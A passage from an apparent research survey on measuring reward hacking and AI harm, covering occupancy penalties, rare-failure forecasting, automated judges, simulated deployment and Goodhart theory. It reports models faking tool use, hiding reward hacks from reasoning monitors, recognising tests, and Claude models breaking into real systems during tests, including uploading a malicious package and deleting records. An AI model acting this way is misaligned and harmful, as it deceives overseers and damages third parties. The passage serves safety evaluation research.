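| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
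| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as action | same as action | not tested |

Without a penalty, every policy became much worse than the reference. In the glucose task, penalties on actions prevented this but gave no improvement. When applied to occupancy measures, the chi-squared penalty achieved 86 per cent of the improvement from training on the true reward, and the KL penalty achieved 81 per cent. Comparing occupancy measures instead of actions therefore mattered far more here than the choice of divergence. In the tomato task, both choices mattered. Chi-squared did no better than KL when applied to actions, but much better when applied to occupancy measures.

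The advantage was smaller elsewhere. In traffic, penalties on actions already achieved about 70 per cent of the possible improvement. In the pandemic, even the best penalty, which compared only the situations reached, achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement, with a result of −10.24.

These figures are for the best penalty strength that Laidlaw and colleagues tried, which they chose using the true reward. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that nobody could do this in practice, when the true reward is unknown. The theorem does suggest a strength, but that strength depends on the correlation ρ, and computing ρ also requires the true reward.

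### Why the difference disappears in single-answer chat

The chatbot row has no separate figures for occupancy because the two kinds of distance are the same when a run is one prompt and one answer. The policy doesn't affect which prompts arrive, so the occupancy measure is the fixed probability of the prompt times the policy's probability of the answer, and the prompt's probability cancels in any ratio. The usual KL penalty is therefore already an occupancy penalty for an ordinary chatbot trained on single answers. Chi-squared did better than KL in this test, but only by 0.13, and the KL results varied by more than that between runs.

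An agent's actions affect the situations it faces later. For example, after it changes a file, it reads the changed version, and after it sends an email, it reads the reply. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore expected the two distances to differ once developers began to train language models over many turns or with tools.

### The costs of an occupancy distance

Action probabilities can be read directly from a model, but nobody can calculate how often it will reach each situation in a complex environment. Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the situations and actions of the current policy from those of the reference policy. A perfect discriminator would output the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' occupancy measures. The discriminator has to keep learning because the current policy keeps changing.

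Liu and colleagues found that in the original implementation the discriminator got too few updates, and policies still visited situations that the reference never reached. Training the discriminator more thoroughly made these visits much rarer. They also prove an upper bound on the error of the estimated ratio. The bound shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes sixteen times as much data. Chi-squared depends most on situations that are very unlikely under the reference, which are also the ones with the least data. In the glucose and pandemic simulations, the discriminator flagged no unfamiliar situations. Liu and colleagues suggest that it may have had too little training or been unable to detect such rare events.

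Their own method looks for the policy that does best under the worst true reward consistent with a given correlation. This gives a slightly better guarantee. In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.8 and a χ² of 1, the guaranteed improvement rises from 0.375 to 0.46 standard deviations. They still had to choose the correlation by trying several values, and they say there is no principled way to do so.

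Staying near the reference may also rule out the improvement one wants. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested this in four small grid worlds. For each world, they trained a safe policy as the reference, a policy that hacks the proxy, and a policy on the true reward. They then checked whether any strength of occupancy penalty would rank the third policy above the other two. In one world, no strength did so in any of ten runs. In two others, the result depended on how they turned the trained networks into policies, with a suitable strength existing in at most 60 per cent of runs and sometimes in none. In the fourth, every run had a suitable strength under at least one version of the test.

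Their test compares only three policies, and a real optimiser could settle on a compromise between them, as Laidlaw and colleagues' tomato-watering policy may have done. But it identifies a problem with penalising distance, which is that the penalty favours the hack if the best policy is further from the reference than the hacking policy is. Opryshko and colleagues don't use distances. Their method predicts how learning from each new experience would change the policy, and discards the experience if that change would lower a learned estimate of the return. It needs some initial data known to be free of hacking.

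### Agents built on language models

No one seems to have published a test of an occupancy distance on language-model agents yet. The closest evidence is in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026), which turned a set of grid worlds into text and trained Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to play them. The training included a KL penalty with a small coefficient of 0.01.

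In one game, the agent is supposed to complete laps of a track, but it earns rewards for stepping onto arrow tiles. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. The two larger ones ended with a proxy reward of about 22 and a true reward near 0, when completing laps would have earned about 50. Before training, the models played badly but showed no such gap between the two rewards. Çağatan and Zhao did not vary the penalty, so a heavier one might have helped.

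An action-level distance can miss this exploit because every move in it is an ordinary step onto a neighbouring tile. The agent's behaviour is unusual because it spends all its time on two tiles, so its occupancy distance from a policy that completes laps would be large. That measure would still need a good reference policy, since GPT-5-mini got stuck in the same loop without any training on the game.

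To apply the idea to a real agent, an evaluator must decide what counts as a situation. One option is the complete text of the run so far. The evaluator then needs no discriminator, because the environment's probabilities cancel and the occupancy ratio is the product of the two models' probability ratios for everything the agent has written. Evaluators already sum the logarithms of these ratios to estimate KL divergence on text. But every change of wording affects the occupancy ratio. At 0.02 nats per token, the low end of the usual range for fine-tuning, an agent that writes 100,000 tokens diverges from its reference by 2,000 nats. Chi-squared is then at least e²⁰⁰⁰ − 1, which is too large for Laidlaw and colleagues' theorem to guarantee anything.

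The other option is to describe situations more coarsely, such as by which files exist, what the agent has sent and which permissions it holds. Differences in wording then no longer count, and the distance can shrink but not grow. But the evaluator again needs a discriminator, and the guarantee holds only if the description includes everything the true reward depends on. Someone therefore has to decide in advance which features of the world matter, much as an evaluator who reports agreement on grave decisions has to know which ones are grave.

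## Measuring harmful outcomes of language models

An evaluator can run a model and score what happens without a reference policy. But "outcome" can mean whether the model completed its task, whether a judge rated its conduct as harmful, or what damage followed.

Bad conduct and harmful outcomes often occur separately. In what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, a model does arithmetic with its browser tool while behaving as if it had searched the web. A judge will rate this as deceptive, but the user may well get the right answer, and the damage is close to nothing. An agent that tries to break into a company's server and fails has also behaved badly without damaging anything. In contrast, an agent that deletes the only copy of a file on a confused user's instructions has caused a loss, even though it may have done its task and broken no rule.

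Most safety figures for language models measure behavior, usually as the share of answers that another model rates as harmful. When an agent works for hours, rating each action separately can miss the purpose of the whole run. For such agents, OpenAI also asks, "what outcome is this sequence of actions working toward?"

### Expected harm

To get from conduct to damage, an evaluator also needs to know how often people use the model and how bad each failure is. For failures of several kinds k, expected harm is

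$$H=\sum_k N_k\,p_k\,s_k$$

Here p_k is the probability that the failure happens in one use, s_k is its severity (the average damage when it happens), and N_k is the exposure (the number of uses in which it could happen). The figures below are invented.

| Failure | Probability per use | Exposure | Damage per case | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims a search it never made | 1 in 10,000 | 1 billion | $0.10 | $10,000 |
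| Deletes a user's files | 1 in 1 million | 100 million | $1,000 | $100,000 |
| Destroys a company's records | 1 in 100 million | 100 million | $50 million | $50 million |

The model makes false claims about searches 100,000 times and destroys a company's records about once, but the destroyed records account for over 99 per cent of the expected damage.

Testing the model alone can measure only the probability. Exposure rises when a developer gives the same model access to more systems, and severity falls when a company keeps good backups. Severity is the hardest factor to estimate because there are few past cases to average and, if damage is heavy-tailed, the next case may be far worse than all the earlier ones combined.

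### What clean tests can rule out

If a failure has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 10,000 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion uses. To lower that limit to one in a billion, an evaluator would need three billion tests without a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) puts typical test sets at hundreds to thousands of queries and the use of deployed models at billions of queries a day, so three billion tests would be roughly a day's traffic.

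Even this limit is optimistic, because it assumes that the test prompts resemble real use, that the judge detects every failure, and that the model behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere.

### Forecasting from the most failure-prone prompts

Jones and colleagues get past the limit by extracting more information from each prompt. They measure its elicitation probability, which is the chance that the prompt gets a harmful answer. One answer shows only whether the model failed that time, and a prompt that the model refused may still have had, say, one chance in a million of getting a harmful answer. An evaluator can compute the probability of a specific harmful text in a single pass by multiplying the token probabilities, but has to sample the same prompt many times to estimate the probability of harmful answers in general.

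The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Compute the elicitation probability p of every test prompt.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the tiny probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score higher.
4. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in deployment.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, and holds if the scores have a certain common kind of tail. If Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, the line is equivalent to

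$$-\ln Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

with constants C and k taken from the fit. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The logarithm has shrunk by a third, so it should shrink by another third with each further factor of ten. The forecast is then about one in 460 for the worst of 10,000 prompts and one in 60 for the worst of 100,000. A tester who took one answer from each of the first 1,000 prompts would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

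To test the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 requests for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 of these requests to make forecasts for Claude models, then checked the forecasts against much larger sets. They also wrote 100,000 system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model) and measured how often each led a model to choose power-seeking, self-preserving or self-exfiltrating actions in multiple-choice questions. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The errors below are in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

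| Forecast | Average error, top ten | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst request | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of requests above a set danger level | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer, from 1,000 requests | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Probability of a misaligned choice under the worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that lead to a misaligned choice | 1.05 | 4.10 |

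The forecasts in the first row were within a factor of ten 72 per cent of the time. If that figure and the average error of 1.7 cover the same forecasts, the other 28 per cent must have been off by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average. So the method is usually close but sometimes very wrong, as one would expect from a line through ten points. It tends to overestimate, which is the safer error. It underestimated the worst request 34 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for the bell curve.

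The third row covers a risk that is easy to overlook because each request is so unlikely to succeed. If each of 500,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, someone who tries them all has a 99 per cent chance of getting at least one.

Jones and colleagues forecast at most three powers of ten ahead, because checking longer forecasts would have cost too much. A forecast from 1,000 prompts to a billion spans six powers of ten. They also drew the test and deployment prompts from the same source, whereas real attackers adapt to the model and ordinary users find new uses for it.

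### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Another way to study a rare failure is to sample from a different model q in which it is common, and then correct for the difference. This is importance sampling. For a model π, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is

$$\hat p=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[y_i\text{ is harmful}]\;\frac{\pi(y_i)}{q(y_i)},\qquad y_i\sim q$$

Suppose π gives a certain kind of harmful answer once in a million times and q once in a hundred. A thousand samples from π would almost certainly contain no such answers, while a thousand from q will contain about ten. If π is 10,000 times less likely than q to give each of those ten, the estimated rate for π is 10 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or one in a million.

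Developers usually have a suitable model q to sample from, because they keep versions of a model from before its safety training was complete. Pernice and Aranguri blended Qwen 3 4B with a less safe variant of itself and estimated its rare harmful behaviours with 30 times fewer samples than direct testing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* uses importance sampling to estimate the chance that a given prompt gets a harmful answer. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* compares searching for inputs that cause a rare output with extrapolating from the model's internal activity, though only in small models.

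The weakness of all such sampling is the choice of q. If safety training introduced a failure, the older version may rarely show it, and the estimate will probably be far too low.

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes exploring rare events from estimating how likely they are. Red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model, mostly does the first. An attacker who finds a prompt that breaks the model has proved that the failure exists, but an optimised prompt may be so odd that no user would ever type it.

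### Replaying real conversations

Tests can also mislead because their prompts differ from those in ordinary use. In late 2025, OpenAI began to report results on Production Benchmarks, which it built from real conversations chosen because existing models had handled them badly. In its report on GPT-5.4, OpenAI warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic", so they can't serve as p in the formula for expected harm.

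Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method for forecasting how often a model will misbehave after release. They take a uniform sample of recent conversations between users and the current model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. They use an automated audit to find new kinds of misbehaviour, then have another model grade the replies for each known kind. The share of bad replies is the forecast. After release, the same grader scores real conversations with the new model, so anyone with access can check the forecast.

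Researchers at OpenAI tried this on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, covering 20 categories of misbehaviour ranging from disallowed sexual content to lying about tool use. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. The hard prompts did so in 7 of 13, which is about what chance would produce.

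Over 60 combinations of category and release, the forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. That sounds better than it is, because some misbehaviours are simply far more common than others, and any forecast that knows which is which will correlate well. A harder test is whether the simulation beats the assumption that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, it did so in 11 of 20 categories and was no better on average. It did win in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, and those are the cases where a developer most needs a warning. (These forecasts were not quite made in advance either. Williams and colleagues fixed them before looking at the results, but after GPT-5.4 was out and with a correction to the method made since its release.)

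The simulation's largest error was on calculator hacking. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and compared the results with what it had done there. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one, such as tools that behaved differently. If the two environments had matched, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

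That remaining error arises because the new model replies in conversations that the old model helped create. Measuring an imitator only on the expert's own runs has the same problem. The error was small in ordinary chat, where each simulation covers a single reply.

The situations an agent faces depend much more on what it did before. It may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and websites, and letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model simulate the tools' replies, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI staff. A third model then saw pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. At first, it wrongly picked the simulated session only 11.6 per cent of the time. When the simulator could also consult the original session, a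 copy of the code, past tool replies and read-only network services, this rose to 49.5 per cent, almost the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

Outsiders have no access to OpenAI's conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, present this as a way for governments and independent researchers to check models themselves. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. That is accurate enough to show which failures are common, but the WildChat forecasts correctly identified the better of two models only 64 per cent of the time.

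The sampling limit applies here too. For new kinds of misbehaviour, Williams and colleagues set their detection threshold at a rate of about 0.003 per cent, which is 3/n for 100,000 conversations. A catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations has less than a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for it, which is importance sampling applied to prompts.

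### Errors by automated judges

Nobody can read a million conversations, so a model usually does the rating. Let f be the share of harmless answers that the judge wrongly flags and s the share of harmful ones that it catches. If the true rate is p, the judge reports

$$q=s\,p+f\,(1-p)$$

When harm is rare, most of the answers a judge flags are false positives. Suppose a judge catches 90 per cent of harmful answers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. If 1 in 10,000 answers is harmful, it flags 1.01 per cent of all answers. If harm becomes ten times as common, it flags 1.09 per cent. In 50,000 answers at the lower rate, about five are harmful, and the judge flags about 500 harmless ones. Google DeepMind ran automated raters on 50,000 real prompts from users of its AI Studio and noted that many of the positives were probably false.

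An evaluator who knew s and f could solve the equation for p, but at these rates even a tiny error in f can produce an error larger than p itself. In practice, someone has to read the flagged cases, which removes false alarms but doesn't find harm the judge missed. If the judge catches only half of all failures, the upper limit on p after a test that finds no failures doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

Checking a forecast against real use doesn't expose these errors if the same judge scores both. Williams and colleagues say their rates reflect what the graders report, so a type of deception the graders miss could go undetected both before and after release. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, uses users' responses to a model's wrong behavior as a partly independent signal, but this works only if the user notices the behavior.

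Many judges also read the model's written reasoning, since deception is hard to identify from an answer alone. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), shows how this can go wrong. Google analysed a small training run, not part of any production model, in which the reward process had access to the model's reasoning. Over the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning. But features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26 per cent more frequent, and the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

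Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26 per cent. For every 100 hacks at the start, 89 open and 11 silent, there would be 126 at the end, 80 open and 46 silent. An evaluator who counted only open hacks would have reported a 10 per cent improvement, and one who counted suspicious words would have reported a 61 per cent improvement, even though the model was hacking more. In a comparable run where the reward process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as at the start, so training on the reasoning probably caused the silence.

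This was a small run, and developers can avoid the mistake by not basing the reward on the model's reasoning. But in December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several properties that monitoring depends on are weakening in the models it tests before release.

### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is in a test may behave better there than elsewhere. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete runs by another copy of itself and classify each as real use or a test. They also measured how often the copy that produced the runs had engaged in metagaming, their term for reasoning about how it was being overseen.

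| Source of the runs | Classified as a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 62% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 29% |
| AIME, a mathematics benchmark | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The classifier mostly relied on obvious cues, such as questions phrased like an exam. The first column shows what a model can infer when asked, and the second is closer to what it considers unprompted. By both measures, replayed conversations resemble real use, unlike the standard tests.

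In the worst case, a model misbehaves only when it fails to recognise the test. If it recognises a share r of the tests, only the remaining n(1 − r) tests are informative, and the limit after a clean result becomes

$$p_{\max}\approx\frac{3}{n(1-r)}$$

With 10,000 clean tests and r at 99 per cent, the limit is 3 per cent instead of 0.03 per cent. Real models are probably not that calculating, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) state in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment tests. In January 2026, the evaluation company Apollo Research examined early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the model's system card, which Ivanov quotes, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but didn't think it could learn much from the results because the model so often mentioned that it was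 being tested.

### Four break-ins during testing

That same month, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real outside systems during a cybersecurity test. This was one of four such incidents that Anthropic analysed in September 2026. All four occurred in exercises built by the same outside partner. In these exercises, a model has to retrieve secret information from a target machine. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access.

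In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 registered an account with PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and uploaded three versions of a malicious package. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to get into a security company's database. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. An internal research model broke into third parties' accounts and stopped once it identified them as real.

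Conduct and damage are different measures here. Anthropic rates Mythos 5's conduct as the most worrying because the model ignored strong evidence that its surroundings were real. It considers Opus 4.7's conduct much less worrying because that model recognised the company as real but believed it was part of the exercise. Opus 4.7 still deleted the company's records, however, and the company might rank the two models differently.

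The sampling limit also applies here. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs to find the first three incidents, which occurred in six of those runs, or about 4 in 100,000. A random sample of 10,000 runs would have had a 65 per cent chance of containing none of the six. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

But a rate of 4 in 100,000 is an average over mostly harmless situations. When Anthropic recreated the circumstances in a simulation, using an exercise that couldn't be solved within its permitted scope, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Exposure therefore has to be counted separately for each kind of situation. If this kind of exercise became a hundred times as common, the harm would rise almost a hundredfold even if the model stayed the same.

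Anthropic's tests before release had revealed milder cases of the two underlying problems, recklessness and a tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence. They did not show that either was this severe, because no test had combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no legitimate solution. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time in the recreated exercise. This figure is hard to interpret because they did so only after stating, correctly this time, that the environment was simulated.

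These runs were also hard to judge. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures, largely because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that assessment after rerunning Mythos 5 from midway points in the run with edited evidence. When the environment looked more real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but barely changed its behaviour, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. A new automated monitor that reads the model's reasoning also missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's claim that nothing was real. In tests, Anthropic's live monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught this behaviour.

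Better isolation would have prevented the damage in these four cases, but it would not have helped in a separate incident mentioned in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online during the institute's tests.

### Only what the setting allowed

The main objection to outcome measures is that they show only what the tested setting allowed. Gleave and colleagues' system that ranks B and C in the wrong order does no harm as long as A is available. If the network had been sealed as intended, Mythos 5's attempts to reach PyPI would have failed, and an evaluator measuring damage would have recorded none, even though the model's dispositions were the same. Replayed conversations have the same problem because they contain only requests that people made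 to an older model with fewer abilities and permissions.

Of the three measures, only outcomes are in units of harm. A developer deciding whether to release a model can't make much use of a KL divergence of 0.5 nats or a Pearson distance of 0.1 until someone has used outcome data to show how much harm tends to accompany it. Outcome measures depend on their settings, but so do the other two, through the coverage distribution or the choice of prompts.

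The reply is convincing for failures that happen often enough to count, in settings that an evaluator can reproduce. It is much weaker for an agent about to receive access that no earlier model had. An evaluator can then vary the setting and run the model many times, because a single good outcome may be luck. The internal research model that stopped its attack looked like the one reassuring case of the four, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points in the transcript, it continued attacking in most runs.

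## What happens to each measure as models become more capable

Running a model many times shows how it behaves, but a developer usually also wants to know how its successor will behave. The successor may come closer to the best policy for its reward and may be able to take actions the earlier model could not. A measurement of the earlier model stays useful only if it still bounds or predicts the successor's behavior.

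Distances between rewards look safest as models become more capable, because a reward function doesn't change when the model trained on it improves. The soundness theorem for STARC distances, for instance, covers every policy in a given environment, however capable. It is not yet settled how close a proxy must be to the true reward before a developer can safely optimise the proxy as far as possible.

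### Proxies that are safe to optimise without limit

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that switching from π to π′ raises the proxy return and lowers the true return:

$$J_P(\pi)<J_P(\pi')\quad\text{and}\quad J(\pi)>J(\pi')$$

If no such policies exist, the proxy is unhackable, and no amount of optimisation can make things worse.

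Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. People value each clean room at 1. The proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen. If the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, this proxy is unhackable. Any plan with a higher proxy score cleans more of the two rewarded rooms and can give up only the kitchen, which is worth no more than either of them.

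Now suppose the robot learns to clean the garage, which people also value at 1 and the proxy also ignores. People would prefer that it clean the kitchen and the garage rather than only the attic, but the proxy scores the first plan 0 and the second 1. The same proxy has become hackable because the robot can do more.

Allowing random choices has the same effect, even without the garage. The proxy gives 0.5 to a robot that cleans the attic half the time and 0 to one that always cleans the kitchen, but people value them at 0.5 and 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, over the set of all policies, including those that choose at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return.

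This is because each reward defines a direction in the space of occupancy measures, as with STARC distances. If two rewards' directions differ at all, some change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. Any policy that takes every action with some probability can be changed slightly in this way. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy, or nearly deterministic, doesn't rule out such changes, because there is still room to move in every direction.

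Any finite list of policies has non-trivial unhackable proxies. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a list of two, a reference policy and the best policy for a repaired reward. But a guarantee for a list no longer holds when a model can follow a policy that isn't on it, as the garage example shows. Training can also shift a language model's probabilities in almost any direction, so the case of all policies is more relevant.

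Laidlaw and colleagues consider this definition "clearly too restrictive" as a test of whether a proxy is reasonable. Skalse and colleagues accept that it is strict. The definition counts policies with a low proxy return and a high true return, which optimisation is unlikely to find, and a hackable proxy may never be hacked in practice. The theorem therefore rules out a perfect guarantee for an imperfect proxy, but it does not show how much optimisation a given error allows.

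### Why the true reward turns down

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai et al., 2023) measures how far a proxy reward is from the true reward by θ, the angle between them, which is the same angle that underlies STARC distances.

The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Optimisation starts inside it and moves in the direction of the proxy. As long as θ is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. When the path reaches a face, it can't leave the solid, so it follows the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy. The true reward may then rise or fall.

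A two-dimensional example shows when the true reward falls. Suppose the proxy and the true reward are vectors of length 1, with the proxy pointing straight up and the true reward pointing 30 degrees to the left of it. The table gives the gain in each reward per unit of distance travelled.

| Part of the path | Proxy gain | True gain, face leads left | True gain, face leads right |
|---|---|---|---|
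| Inside, straight up | 1 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Along a face that rises at 40 degrees | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.17 |
| Along a face that rises at 20 degrees | 0.34 | 0.77 | −0.17 |

The true reward can fall only once the proxy gain drops below sin θ, which is 0.5 here. Karwowski and colleagues prove this for any number of dimensions and turn it into a stopping rule. Training should stop at the first step where

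$$\frac{J_P(\pi_{i+1})-J_P(\pi_i)}{\lVert\mu_{\pi_{i+1}}-\mu_{\pi_i}\rVert}<\sin(\theta)\,\lVert R_P\rVert$$

Here J_P is the average proxy reward per step, μ is the occupancy measure, and ‖R_P‖ is the length of the proxy's canonical form. On a path of steepest ascent, the left side never increases, so the path reaches the shallow faces last. A stronger optimiser will reach shallow faces that a weaker one with the same proxy may not.

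In small simulated environments with random rewards, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of the experiments, as it does in the over-optimisation curves for language models. The stopping rule always prevented the fall, but it lost an average of 10 to 44 per cent of the reward, depending on the environment. It loses reward because it is designed for the worst possible direction of the true reward. In the example, if the face leads left, stopping at 20 degrees forgoes a gain of 0.77 per unit.

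To use the rule, a developer needs an upper limit on θ. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of training data or from expensive expert judgements. If the estimate is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. New actions also change the shape of the solid, so a limit and a stopping point worked out for one model may not suit a successor that can do more.

### An error of one degree

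*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that in some environments even a very small angle is too large. Its example has three situations, and the agent can move or stay. Many other numbers would work as well as the ones below.

| Situation | What happens there | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Moving reaches the instrumental goal 1 time in 100 | 0 | 0 |
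| Instrumental goal | The agent can stay, or move to the terminal goal | −1 | 1 |
| Terminal goal | The agent returns to the common situation | 100 | 100 |

People want the agent to keep moving. When it does, it spends 98 per cent of its time in the common situation and about 1 per cent in each of the other two. Its average true reward is then 0.97 and its average proxy reward is 0.99. If it stays at the instrumental goal instead, the proxy reward rises to 1 and the true reward falls to −1, the worst possible result in this environment.

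With the three situations weighted equally, the two rewards have a correlation of 0.99985, equivalent to a Pearson distance of 0.009 or an angle of one degree. An agent not quite capable enough to find the last 1 per cent of proxy reward does almost exactly what people want. In Karwowski and colleagues' picture, the terminal goal is so hard to reach that the solid is nearly flat on top, so a tiny tilt moves the best policy to the opposite corner.

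This particular error is a natural one to make. People often choose something for what it leads to, as when someone who dislikes vegetables eats them for their health. A system that learns from such choices may conclude that vegetables are the goal. Marklund and colleagues describe the resulting proxy as a mixture of the true reward r and the value V*, which measures how good the future looks from each situation under the best policy:

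$$c\,\hat r+k=(1-\beta)\,r+\beta V_*$$

The constants c and k only rescale and shift the proxy. In the example, the instrumental goal has a value of about 97 relative to the common situation, close to the terminal goal's 99, so the best policy changes once β exceeds about 2 per cent. For any fixed β, the same collapse occurs if the terminal reward is large enough and hard enough to reach again. β is 1 if people compare single steps and take into account what they expect to follow, because the standard method of learning rewards from choices then recovers the value function itself.

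Adding the change in value at each step would have been harmless, because that is potential shaping, but adding the value itself rewards the agent for waiting. In one published case, an agent trained on a learned reward in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* climbed to the top rung of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that repeats short exercises forever, because a cured patient would stop coming.

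The theorem covers only the three-situation example, and real learned rewards are unlikely to be exact mixtures of this kind. But the conditions don't seem unusual, since they require only a valuable result that can't be repeated often and a promising halfway point where the agent can stay.

### Abrupt changes in larger agents

By 2022 there was experimental evidence that greater capability alone could bring out a flaw in a reward. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, kept flawed rewards fixed and made the agents stronger. They built nine proxy rewards for simulations of traffic, a pandemic and glucose control, and for the Atari game *Riverraid*. They varied the size of the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

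With five of the nine proxies, larger agents earned more proxy reward and less true reward. In four of those five, the agents' behaviour shifted suddenly, which Pan and colleagues call a phase transition. In the motorway simulation, small networks learned to let cars merge by slightly slowing the traffic. Networks above a certain size blocked the slip road instead, as in Laidlaw and colleagues' example.

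Capabilities other than model size also mattered. When the traffic agent could control acceleration more finely, its proxy reward stayed about the same but its true reward fell. In the pandemic simulation, more testing gave the agent better information but slightly lowered the true reward.

One of the five cases, glucose control, depends on whose wishes count, but the four abrupt cases don't. For glucose control, Pan and colleagues used the cost to a patient with little money as the true reward and health risk as the proxy, roughly the reverse of Laidlaw and colleagues' choice. In *Riverraid*, larger agents mostly did better on both rewards, so greater scale doesn't always lower the true reward when the proxy is flawed.

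Pan and colleagues also measured the correlation between the proxy and true rewards over 30 runs of each agent. The correlation was positive in most cases, including some where hacking occurred, but it was lower for fully trained agents than for the same agents early in training. A correlation measured on a weak policy can therefore overstate how closely the proxy will track the true reward under a strong one.

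### Reward hacking across model generations

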